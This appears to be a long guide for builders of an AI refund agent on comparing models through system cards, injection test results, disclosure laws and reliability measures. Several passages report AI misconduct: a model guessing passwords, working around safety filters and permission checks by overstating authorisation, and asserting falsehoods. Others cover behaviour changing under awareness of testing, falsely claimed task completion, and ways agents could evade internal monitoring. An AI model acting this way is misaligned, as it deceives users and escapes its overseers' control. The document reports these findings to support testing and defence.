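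The argument about exclusion applies less well to refunds, because their number isn't fixed. Suppose three shops each wrongly refuse 10% of valid claims. The total number of wrong refusals is the same whether or not the errors coincide, but a customer with a valid claim at each shop is refused by all three one time in a thousand if the errors are independent, and one time in ten if they coincide completely.

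Using different models may not prevent agents from failing together. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% received none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

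### When a second model is worth its cost

A different model helps most when it is about as accurate as the one it checks. Chen tried 455 combinations of three models. On hard questions, a majority vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group, because weaker models outvoted it. When the three models were similarly accurate, combining their answers was on average 2.7 points more accurate than combining three answers from the best one.

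In that last comparison, errors had a correlation of 0.80 between answers from the same model and 0.42 between different models. Those figures come from exam questions, but they can illustrate the choice for a refund agent. Suppose the agent wrongly approves or refuses 10% of claims, a checker decides each claim separately, and a person correctly settles every disagreement. For 1,000 claims, the formula for joint failure gives:

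| Checker | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct decisions disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the same model | 18 | 82 | 18 |
| Different model, also wrong 10% of the time | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| Different model, wrong 20% of the time | 30 | 70 | 130 |

If a wrong decision costs the shop $24 and a review costs $3, using a different but equally accurate model as the checker saves $936 per 1,000 claims, before the cost of running it. A second copy of the agent's model saves $324. The weaker model saves only $240 because so many of its objections are mistaken. Replacing the agent's model with one that errs 5% of the time would save $1,200 without any reviews, so a builder should look for a better model before adding a checker.

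Gorbett and colleagues also found that mixing model families has limited benefit. They tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to infer from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

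A second model is therefore worth paying for when it is nearly as accurate as the first, fails on different cases, and checks decisions where a mistake costs much more than a review. The builder can test for shared failures by running both models on past claims whose correct decisions are known and counting the claims both get wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a method for finding some shared errors without known answers. Each model separately judges two opposite statements, such as "this order qualifies for a refund" and "this order does not qualify for a refund". If both models accept both statements, they have certainly made the same mistake. If both reject the true statement and accept the false one, the builder cannot tell their answers from correct ones, so the method gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

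## What developers' documents tell a builder, and how far to rely on them

Testing shows a builder what a model does, but not how its developer trained it. The developer knows what data it used, which behaviours the training accidentally rewarded, and what went wrong when its staff used the model before release. Builders learn these things only if the developer publishes them.

Developers' documents can reveal problems that few builders would think to check for, such as a refund agent guessing passwords. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which sets out the model's test results and known faults, reports that some exercises in operating a computer accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, such as passwords, during reinforcement learning. Related cheating then appeared in exercises that Anthropic had kept out of training. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises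 from future training runs, but that doesn't change what Fable 5.1 already learned.

The second example is too rare for most builders to find. When Anthropic monitored its own use of the model, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At that rate, a test of 500 cases would have less than a 5% chance of showing the behaviour once or more.

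### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the first standard form for such documents in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to release each model with a short "model card" covering its intended uses, training data, test data, results and caveats. Most important to them was that the results be broken down by groups of people and by conditions of use. One of their sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model classified an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. An overall accuracy figure would not have shown this difference.

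A short card could cover the smile detector because it did one job, but a language model does thousands, and its developer usually surrounds it with filters that change what users get. Developers now often publish a "system card", which covers the model and some of those safeguards. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023. The card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, with 13 pages on the safety of agents and 27 on the model's possible welfare. It covers the training data in one paragraph, which describes a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

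Microsoft's transparency notes have a different purpose. The one for Foundry Agent Service covers a product that runs many models, so most of it is advice on suitable uses and safe design, such as giving an agent only the tools it needs.

| | Model card (2019 proposal) | Microsoft's note on its agent service | Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model | A service that runs many models | One model, with and without safeguards |
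| Test results | Broken down by group and condition | None | Many, from different harnesses |
| Training data | Its own section | Nothing specific | One paragraph |
| Advice on building | Caveats and recommendations | Most of the document | Very little |

These leave out some of what a builder most needs. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for builders, describes behaviors of that model such as stopping before the work is done, growing more cautious as a task goes on, and reacting differently to instructions written for earlier models. It also has a section on approvals. The refund agent has to get the customer's agreement before it pays, so its builder should read that section before most of the system card.

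### Following the documents for a refund agent

Suppose the shop builds its refund agent on Microsoft's service with an OpenAI model. The builder starts with the note on the agent service, which advises evaluating the model first and refers readers to another note, on Azure OpenAI, for the general limitations of generative AI. Azure OpenAI is the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. For results on the particular model, the builder then has to go to OpenAI's system card. (The vocabulary changes along the way. In Microsoft's note, a "developer" is the customer who builds the agent.)

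The first note has two warnings that apply to the shop. Microsoft asks customers to think carefully about agents that can make financial transactions, and every refund is a financial transaction. It also warns that a retail agent may serve speakers of under-represented languages less well. But it gives no error rates, so the builder can't tell whether the agent will misread one Swahili complaint in five or one in 500.

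If the shop chooses Claude instead, the Azure OpenAI note doesn't cover its model. In a separate note on its safety evaluation tool, Microsoft states that the models it doesn't sell directly, including Anthropic's, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", so the builder has to read Anthropic's card. Microsoft tells customers to run their own risk and safety evaluations whichever model they choose, and offers the tool for that purpose.

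The tool uses two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One attacks the builder's application to produce test conversations, and the other labels them. The labels cover hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, copyrighted material, and vulnerability to jailbreaks and prompt injection. The tool has no label for a mistake like the refund agent paying out $120 instead of $96.

Even for the risks the tool covers, there is limited evidence that its labels are right. Microsoft compared its severity scores with people's on 500 English texts for each risk, plus some images. The scores matched often for sexual and self-harm content but less often for violence and hate. The guidelines for people and for the tool differed somewhat, so the disagreements are hard to interpret. Each text was a single turn. Microsoft lists longer chats among the tool's supported uses but says that more experiments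 are needed to know whether the findings hold for them. The test therefore didn't cover most of the shop's refund conversations, which usually take several turns and are sometimes in Swahili.

Microsoft also offers evaluators for agents, which score whether an agent interpreted the request correctly, called the right tool with the right values, and kept to its task. These are much closer to what the shop needs, though the builder should first try them on past refunds with known answers.

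### Reading one card closely

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card, published on 1 September 2026, covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity and is open only to vetted customers. Because the underlying model is the same, a result for Mythos 5.1 is often relevant to a builder who can only buy Fable.

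The card's results on prompt injection show why a builder can't simply copy a number out of it. These are the shares of attacks on Fable 5.1 that succeeded:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Coding, older attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
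| Operating a computer, 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | 10 | 2.64% | 0% |

The rates for one model range from zero to almost 57%. To use any of them, the builder has to find out which model answered, how many tries the attacker had, and which harness and safeguards were in place.

#### Which model answered

An older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, gave many of the answers in these tests, because it takes over when Fable 5.1's filters flag a request as a possible cybersecurity or biology risk. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Anthropic reports that none of the 2,826 requests Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so the 56.87% is a finding about Opus 4.8 and the filters.

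That doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks before they reached it. A builder also can't use the model without its filter, so if the agent's work triggers the filter, the rate that matters is the one for the model and filter together.

A refund agent probably won't fall back to the older model often. On Gray Swan's benchmark, about half the coding runs did, but fewer than 10% of the runs in which the agent used other tools did. The rate might be higher for a shop that sells security cameras or laboratory supplies. The builder should find out whether the harness can record which model produced each answer and, if it can, count how many came from the older one.

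#### How many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability a, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

On Gray Swan's benchmark, five of 7,124 runs (0.07%) ended in a successful attack. The formula gives a 1.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, matching the rate in the card, and about a 50% chance in 1,000 attempts. If a shop's agent read 1,000 hostile emails and resisted them as well as Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks, the chance of at least one harmful action would be about even.

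The formula fails badly for coding. At a 9.26% success rate, 200 attempts should break every scenario, but nine of the 40 never broke. With safeguards, the success rate was 2.05%, so 200 attempts should still have broken about 98% of scenarios, but only 18 of the 40 broke. The attacks must have worked repeatedly in some scenarios and never in others. The builder can't tell from an average which kind of scenario the refund agent resembles, so the builder's own test needs many different attacks on each tool that can do damage.

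#### Which harness and safeguards

Anthropic ran the browsing test in Claude Cowork, one of its own products. Cowork's safeguards inspect tool results for hidden instructions before the model acts on them, and block tool calls that look dangerous. With both safeguards on, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded. Anthropic points out that Cowork always inspects tool results, so no Cowork user faces the 2.64% rate. A builder using a different harness may not have this protection. Unless they add something similar, the rate without safeguards is a better guide to their risk.

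The results also depend on where the attacks came from. Anthropic developed the browsing attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so attacks aimed at Fable 5.1 might work more often. But the coding attackers had trained on the same 40 scenarios used in their test, an advantage few real attackers would have.

#### Turning results into tests

Most of the card's other findings on behaviour are too general to predict what a refund agent will do, but they're a good source of test cases:

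| What Anthropic reports | Where it comes from | A test for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 | Automated audit of the model's behaviour | Customers say a manager has approved a late refund. How often does the agent pay? |
| Declines to answer less often than Mythos 5, so gives more right and more wrong answers | Factual questions without reference material | Ask about gift returns when the policy doesn't mention them. Does the agent invent a rule? |
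| Sometimes works around broken permission checks | Anthropic's internal use | Make the refund tool's lock return an error. Does the agent try another way to pay? |
| More often follows builders' instructions to assert minor falsehoods | Tests of honesty under pressure | The instructions promise payment in three days, but the records show ten. What does the agent tell the customer? |
| Picks the right person in 89.9% of questions where the text settles the matter | Short questions designed to reveal social bias | Send identical complaints under different names. Do the decisions differ? |
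| Quality of output varies by language | General statement about the model | Send the same 100 complaints in English and Swahili |

Good results also need to be checked in the builder's own system. Anthropic found the model less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. The builder of the refund agent could check how often it tells customers that a refund has gone through when the payment system has rejected it.

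A developer's tests can also go wrong. Gray Swan found that in earlier cards, some runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before answering, because a default setting had changed. The September card has corrected figures. A builder who had chosen the faster, cheaper setting based on the old figures would have relied on the wrong injection rate. Anthropic also says that its automated audit does little to cover very long tasks or several agents working together, and that outside evaluators, rather than its own tests, caught some recent incidents.

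Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the card for the next version, Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The shop can reduce the problem in its own tests by using real past conversations, with order numbers and typing mistakes left in.

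### Comparing one card with another

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after 5.1 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A builder may therefore have to compare a new card with an old one before finishing the first version of an agent.

Even two figures for the same model on the same benchmark can differ. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported from an earlier card that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The figure in the September card is 4.8%. Between the two cards, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had begun to include answers from fallback models. A builder who compared the old 2.0% with the 1.0% for the newer Fable 5.1 would have thought Opus 5's rate was twice as high, when on the same version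 of the benchmark it was nearly five times as high.

Cards from different developers are even harder to compare. VentureBeat looked at how three developers reported prompt injection for models from around the start of 2026. Anthropic published attack success rates for separate kinds of agent. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but did not break them down by kind of agent or number of attempts. Google described Gemini 3 as its most secure model yet and reported improvements over earlier models without giving the underlying rates. A builder could not have ranked the three from these documents.

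OpenAI's more recent material has a similar gap. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The shop can't work out from that ratio how many flags to expect per thousand refunds, and refunds aren't coding tasks. The model's card is more directly useful. In it, OpenAI says it now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, but finds Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor.

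Gray Swan's benchmark is the closest to a common measure of resistance to prompt injection. In the Fable 5.1 card, the best model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These gaps are large, but the test conditions differed. Claude ran with its standard filters, while Anthropic understands that the other models ran as their developers offer them to the public, possibly with extra safeguards.

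### What the law requires

Article 53(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documentation to anyone who intends to build the model into an AI system. The documentation must give these builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own legal duties. Developers can still protect trade secrets. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

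Annex XII sets out the minimum. It includes:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy and licence
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools and instructions needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it

The list in Annex XII does not include test results. For models with systemic risk, the Act requires a detailed account of evaluation results, but in the technical documentation that developers keep for regulators. A builder could argue that the general clause also covers test results, because nobody can have a "good understanding" of a model's limitations without them, but Annex XII doesn't say this explicitly.

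The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns these duties into a form. Each item is marked as meant for builders, for the EU's AI Office or for national authorities. The form covers details from the model's name and size to its energy use, but has no section for test scores. However, developers who sign the Code's transparency chapter also agree to answer builders' requests for further information needed to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days. The shop could use this commitment to ask how often Fable falls back to another model on customer-service work. The Code is voluntary, and signing it is one way to show compliance with the Act.

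The documentation duty has applied since August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market by then. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report when they release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The report must state the model's intended uses, supported languages and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can include all this information in a system card.

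Of the three, SB 53 comes closest to requiring published results, but only for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through help with a biological weapon. An agent that refunds the wrong amount is far below that threshold. Anthropic lists both SB 53 and the EU's Code among the regimes its compliance framework covers, but neither requires developers to give builders the results most useful to the shop, such as injection results for each kind of agent.

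### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Scores fell partly because the test got harder. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were altered from old ones. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, and now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The group of companies also changed. But some of the decline is real, because Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, no longer published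 how much computing power and energy it used in training.

The effort a company puts into the exercise also affects its score. Seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. The researchers compiled the information for the other six, including Anthropic, from public sources. Microsoft, whose notes the shop reads first, was among the companies that declined to take part, so the Index has no score for it.

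A developer can score high on the Index and still release a weak model, or a model card that is of little use to builders. IBM led the Index with Granite 3.3, but its later Granite 4 Small was the weakest model in Roig's comparison on office tasks. Many indicators, such as water use and the company's organisation chart, are of public interest but don't help a builder choose a model. A builder could look up a handful instead: whether the developer keeps a change log, whether it discloses how far it compresses the model it serves, and whether outsiders can reproduce its tests.

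Wan and colleagues found that most companies publish evaluations, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a builder can't tell whether a high score comes from ability or from having seen the answers. The Index covers flagship models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4. The Fable 5.1 card gives more detail about its test conditions than these findings would suggest.

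Documents about finished agents are scarcer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had an agent-specific system card. Most of the 30 run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a buyer can often read a long card about the model inside an agent but very little about the harness around it.

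### Outside assessors

Nearly all the results in a system card come from the company selling the model, which also chooses what to include. In late 2026, two developers began giving outsiders more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

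Such access can uncover things that a developer might not report or even know. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided OpenAI's internal monitoring, and reports that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to them.

So far the assessors have concentrated on risks from the most powerful models, not on customer service. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes Anthropic's conclusion, in the card, that Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed one of the company's own risk thresholds. He cites METR's estimate that AI has sped up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Someone who had read only the card would have had much less evidence for disputing that conclusion. The assessors help the builder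 of a refund agent mainly indirectly, because a developer that expects outsiders to check its claims has more reason to get them right.

### Why developers withhold information

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Both reasons have some merit. A rival could copy a successful training method, and an attacker could use a published list of prompt injections that work. Test questions also lose their value if they're public, because they can end up in the next model's training data.

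Of the companies that declined to take part in the Transparency Index, one told Wan and colleagues that it doesn't see itself as an AI developer, another that its team was too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The third explanation is hard to reconcile with the results, because the top three companies all sell mainly to businesses. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four business-focused companies scored about five times as many points as the others on questions about data, computing power and other inputs to training.

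Developers can more easily justify keeping their training methods secret than leaving out test conditions. Stating that an attacker had 15 attempts, or that another model answered half the requests, reveals no training method and helps an attacker very little. Developers may have a commercial reason to omit such details, because a low failure rate looks better without them. But Anthropic published them for Fable 5.1, including a 56.87% failure rate that it could have left out, so a company can disclose them and still sell the model.

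### What would make cards comparable

A builder could compare models from their cards if every result came with its conditions in a standard form. The browsing test of Fable 5.1 shows what an entry might look like, since Anthropic's card already contains everything in it:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5.1, final version, with reasoning on |
| Answers by other models | Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts, Opus 5 in 5% |
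| Harness | Claude Cowork |
| Attempts | 10 in each of 110 scenarios |
| Successful attacks without safeguards | 29 of 1,100 attempts, in 10 scenarios |
| Successful attacks with safeguards | 0 of 1,100 attempts |
| Origin of the attacks | Developed against Opus 4.7 |

The form alone wouldn't be enough, because other developers don't run their models in Claude Cowork. An independent tester would have to run all the models on the same tasks in at least two common harnesses, as well as in each developer's own. One harness could favour one developer's models, as Browser-Use favoured Claude on live websites. The tester would also need to keep some tasks secret and rerun older models whenever the tasks changed. Anthropic reran older models on the changed tasks for its Opus 5 card, which revealed the difference between 2.0% and 4.8%.

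The tasks would have to include ordinary work as well as attacks. For a refund agent, the most useful figures would be the share of tool calls with a wrong value and the share of cases the agent gets right on every one of several attempts, both broken down by language. The breakdown would restore a kind of reporting that Mitchell and colleagues asked for in 2019. A shop with Swahili-speaking customers could then use the published figures to rule out a model, instead of discovering the problem in its own tests or from its customers.

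## How to evaluate candidate models before building

Testing every model in every harness would cost too much, so a builder should give many models cheap tests and only a few models expensive ones. Suppose the shop has six candidates for its refund agent, models A to F. All figures for these models and for the shop are illustrative. The shop works in five steps:

1. List the failures it can't accept.
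2. Rule out weak candidates with documents and cheap tests.
3. Run the remaining models in one simple harness on the shop's own cases.
4. Retest the best two in the harness it intends to use.
5. Choose by pass marks that it set before the runs.

### Failures the shop can't accept

The shop decides that the agent must never:

- pay more than the customer paid
- pay anyone else, or any other card
- pay before the customer agrees
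- reveal another customer's details
- obey instructions hidden in an email

Other failures have a dollar cost. Passing an easy case to a person costs $3 in staff time, and a wrong decision costs $24 on average.

Most agent failures do little harm but a few are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), so an evaluation should treat the two kinds separately rather than average them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore keeps its measures separate instead of combining them into one score. It also advises setting minimum results before the runs. A team that sets them afterwards can easily choose minimums that suit the model it already prefers.

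The same work counts forbidden actions that an agent attempts as well as those it completes. The shop also counts both, because an attempt that the harness blocks now could succeed if someone later loosens its checks.

### From six candidates to three

The shop reads the documents first. Model F's developer offers no fixed version, so the model could change at any time, and model E's documentation doesn't list Swahili as a supported language. The shop rules out both before paying for any runs.

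The other four answer 100 questions without tools. Some ask about the refund policy, including points it doesn't cover. Others ask the model to interpret a Swahili complaint, judge a photograph of damaged headphones or write a tool call that nothing will run. (PACE's 100 questions could also serve as a screen, if someone has fitted them to similar models.)

At this stage the shop rejects a model only for weaknesses that software can't fix. Model B often picks the list price instead of the price paid, but the shop keeps it because code can look up the right one. Model D misjudges 11 of 30 photographs, while the other models misjudge three to six. The shop rejects Model D because the harness has nothing to check a photograph against.

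### Test cases from the shop's own work

Published scores on similar work are a poor substitute for testing models on the shop's own cases. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, including refunds, and ran each task 20 times in the same test system. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of attempts at retail tasks but only 8% of attempts at car insurance tasks. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 on retail but 15 points lower on insurance.

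The shop takes 100 past conversations, removes personal details and makes sure the set includes cases where the agent should pay, refuse, ask a question or call a person. Each kind of decision needs its own score, because an overall score could hide a weakness in a kind that few cases call for. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at tasks where the right decision was to go ahead, divert or stop. Of 13 agents, 11 never got a "divert" task right on all three attempts, and the best did so on 11% of them.

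After each run, a program compares the shop's records with the correct result. Like the checks that Li and colleagues wrote, it rejects wrong, missing and extra changes but accepts any valid route to the right result. The shop also checks that the customer agreed before the payment, since the final records wouldn't show that.

Another model plays the customer. In Li and colleagues' tests, the simulated customers were cooperative and kept to one goal, so the shop adds some who lie about dates or change their minds. Staff also read a sample of the conversations, because the program may mark a sensible decision as wrong if the simulated customer invents a fact.

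#### Wrong answer keys

Public benchmarks contain mistakes too. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compared results on the full set with results on the 26 sound tasks and found much higher accuracy on the latter. The agents' confidence also matched their results better on those tasks, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

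To avoid such errors, two staff members decide each case separately, and the shop rewrites or drops any case they still disagree on after discussion. After the first runs, they reread every case that all the models failed. The shop also scores a dummy agent that refuses every request. If this agent passes any case where a refund is due, the scoring program is broken.

#### Models that recognise a test

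A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 did not rule this out. The shop can check for this by running the same case in two versions. One has a customer called Test User and order number 12345, and the other has a realistic name, an ordinary order number and the spelling mistakes of the original message. If the agent follows the policy more often in the first version, its test results probably overstate how well it will follow the policy with real customers. Equal results would be only weak reassurance, because the model may recognise both versions as tests.

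A better check is a trial on live conversations in which the agent proposes each action and a staff member carries it out. This tests the agent with real customers without letting it move money.

Another problem is that models can memorise public test questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it begins with models that read both images and text. The shop gets much of the same protection by keeping its test cases private.

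### What to measure

The shop runs these tests on every model that reaches the agent stage:

| What to measure | Test for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Task success | Are the final records right, with nothing missing or extra? |
| Tool-call accuracy | Did the agent call the right tools, with the right values, in the right order? |
| Consistency | Run the same case several times |
| Robustness to rewording | "Please refund my headphones" and "I want my money back for these" |
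| Robustness to tool faults | A timeout, a renamed field, a lookup that finds nothing |
| Calibration and abstention | Ask for a confidence figure, and include cases that need a person |
| Resistance to injected instructions | Hide instructions in emails, order notes and photographs |
| Staying within permissions | Ask for payment to another card, or lock the refund tool |
| Languages and groups | Send the same complaint in English and Swahili, and under different names |
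| Cost and speed | Count retries, and record the slowest replies as well as the average |

Several of these need a precise definition before two models can be compared. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by researchers at Princeton University, defines 12 measures based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Group | Measure | Definition |
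|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each kind of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps to change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities |
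| Robustness | Tool faults | Success rate with faults ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Rewording | The same ratio after rewording the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a successful run has a higher stated confidence than a failed one |
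| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − average severity of violations (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium, 1 for high) |

Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a case give the same result, right or wrong. A case that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, as does one that fails in all five. A case that succeeds in four of five scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. The shop therefore needs to read this score alongside the success rate.

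Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that is right in 80% of cases and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated. But its stated confidence is useless for choosing which cases to send to a person, because it is the same for every case. The agent's discrimination is 0.5, no better than chance.

The safety measures combine into one score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

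An agent with medium violations in 4% of cases scores 0.98, the same as one with severe violations in 2%. If a severe violation meant giving out a stranger's address, the shop would much prefer the first agent. The Princeton researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide to reliability

The Princeton researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 research tasks from GAIA. They ran each agent on every task five times, then tested it with reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools that had a 20% chance of failing.

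Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on customer service and barely any on research. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed before. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can find more ways to attempt a task.

Models were also more sensitive to wording than to broken tools. Most coped well with the injected faults, but rewording a request reduced some models' accuracy much more than others'. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on customer service tasks but not on research tasks, where it got worse for some of the newest models.

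On τ-bench, every model's most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which strongly supports computing the refund amount in code.

The finding that reliability lags accuracy has limits. The researchers used one harness per benchmark, and a language model judged the violations. Two robustness measures were already near their maximum for most models, which left the overall score less room to rise. The study also stops at models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Consistency has since risen sharply on Google's *Humanity's First Exam*, though that exam involves no tools. A builder shouldn't assume that a new model is as unreliable as the old ones, or that a higher accuracy score makes it reliable.

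Li and colleagues attributed about 80% of failed runs, on average, to tool use, which seems to conflict with the result on broken tools, but their category is broader. It includes lookups that found nothing and actions that the system rejected because a condition wasn't met. After these rejections, agents sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. Trying again can solve a timeout but not a mistyped order number, so the shop needs to test both.

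### How many cases and how many runs

For a success rate p measured on n separate cases, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model succeeds on 85 of 100 test cases, the margin of error is 7 points, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

Running the same cases again narrows the margin of error much less than adding new ones. Li and colleagues ran 507 tasks 20 times each, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of the runs, with a standard error of 1.9 points. With a single run of each task, the standard error would have been about 2.1 points. If all 10,140 runs had been independent, it would have been under 0.5 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test, and only new tasks reduce that part.

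#### Comparing two models

Two models are easier to compare when they are tested on the same tasks, because only the tasks where their results differ matter. If the models are equally good, each of those tasks is equally likely to favour either one. The chance that five such tasks would all favour the same model is then 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.3%, which is above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. With six tasks, the chance is 3.1%. On a 50-task test, one model must therefore lead by at least six tasks, or 12 percentage points, before the gap can be statistically significant.

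Differences in accuracy on real leaderboards are often too small to rule out chance. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) looked at agents on seven benchmarks and kept those whose accuracy no cheaper agent matched. In 27 of 35 steps from one of these agents to the next more expensive one, the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. On one set of software repairs, the leading run cost $170.78 and scored 14.6 points higher than a run that cost $34.16. Even that gap could have been chance, because there were only 48 tasks.

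#### Success on every try

Estimating pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, requires running each task several times. Suppose two models both average 80%. One always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass^4 is 80%. The other has an 80% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task, so its pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Developers can identify the tasks the first model fails and send them to a person, but the second model could fail on any task.

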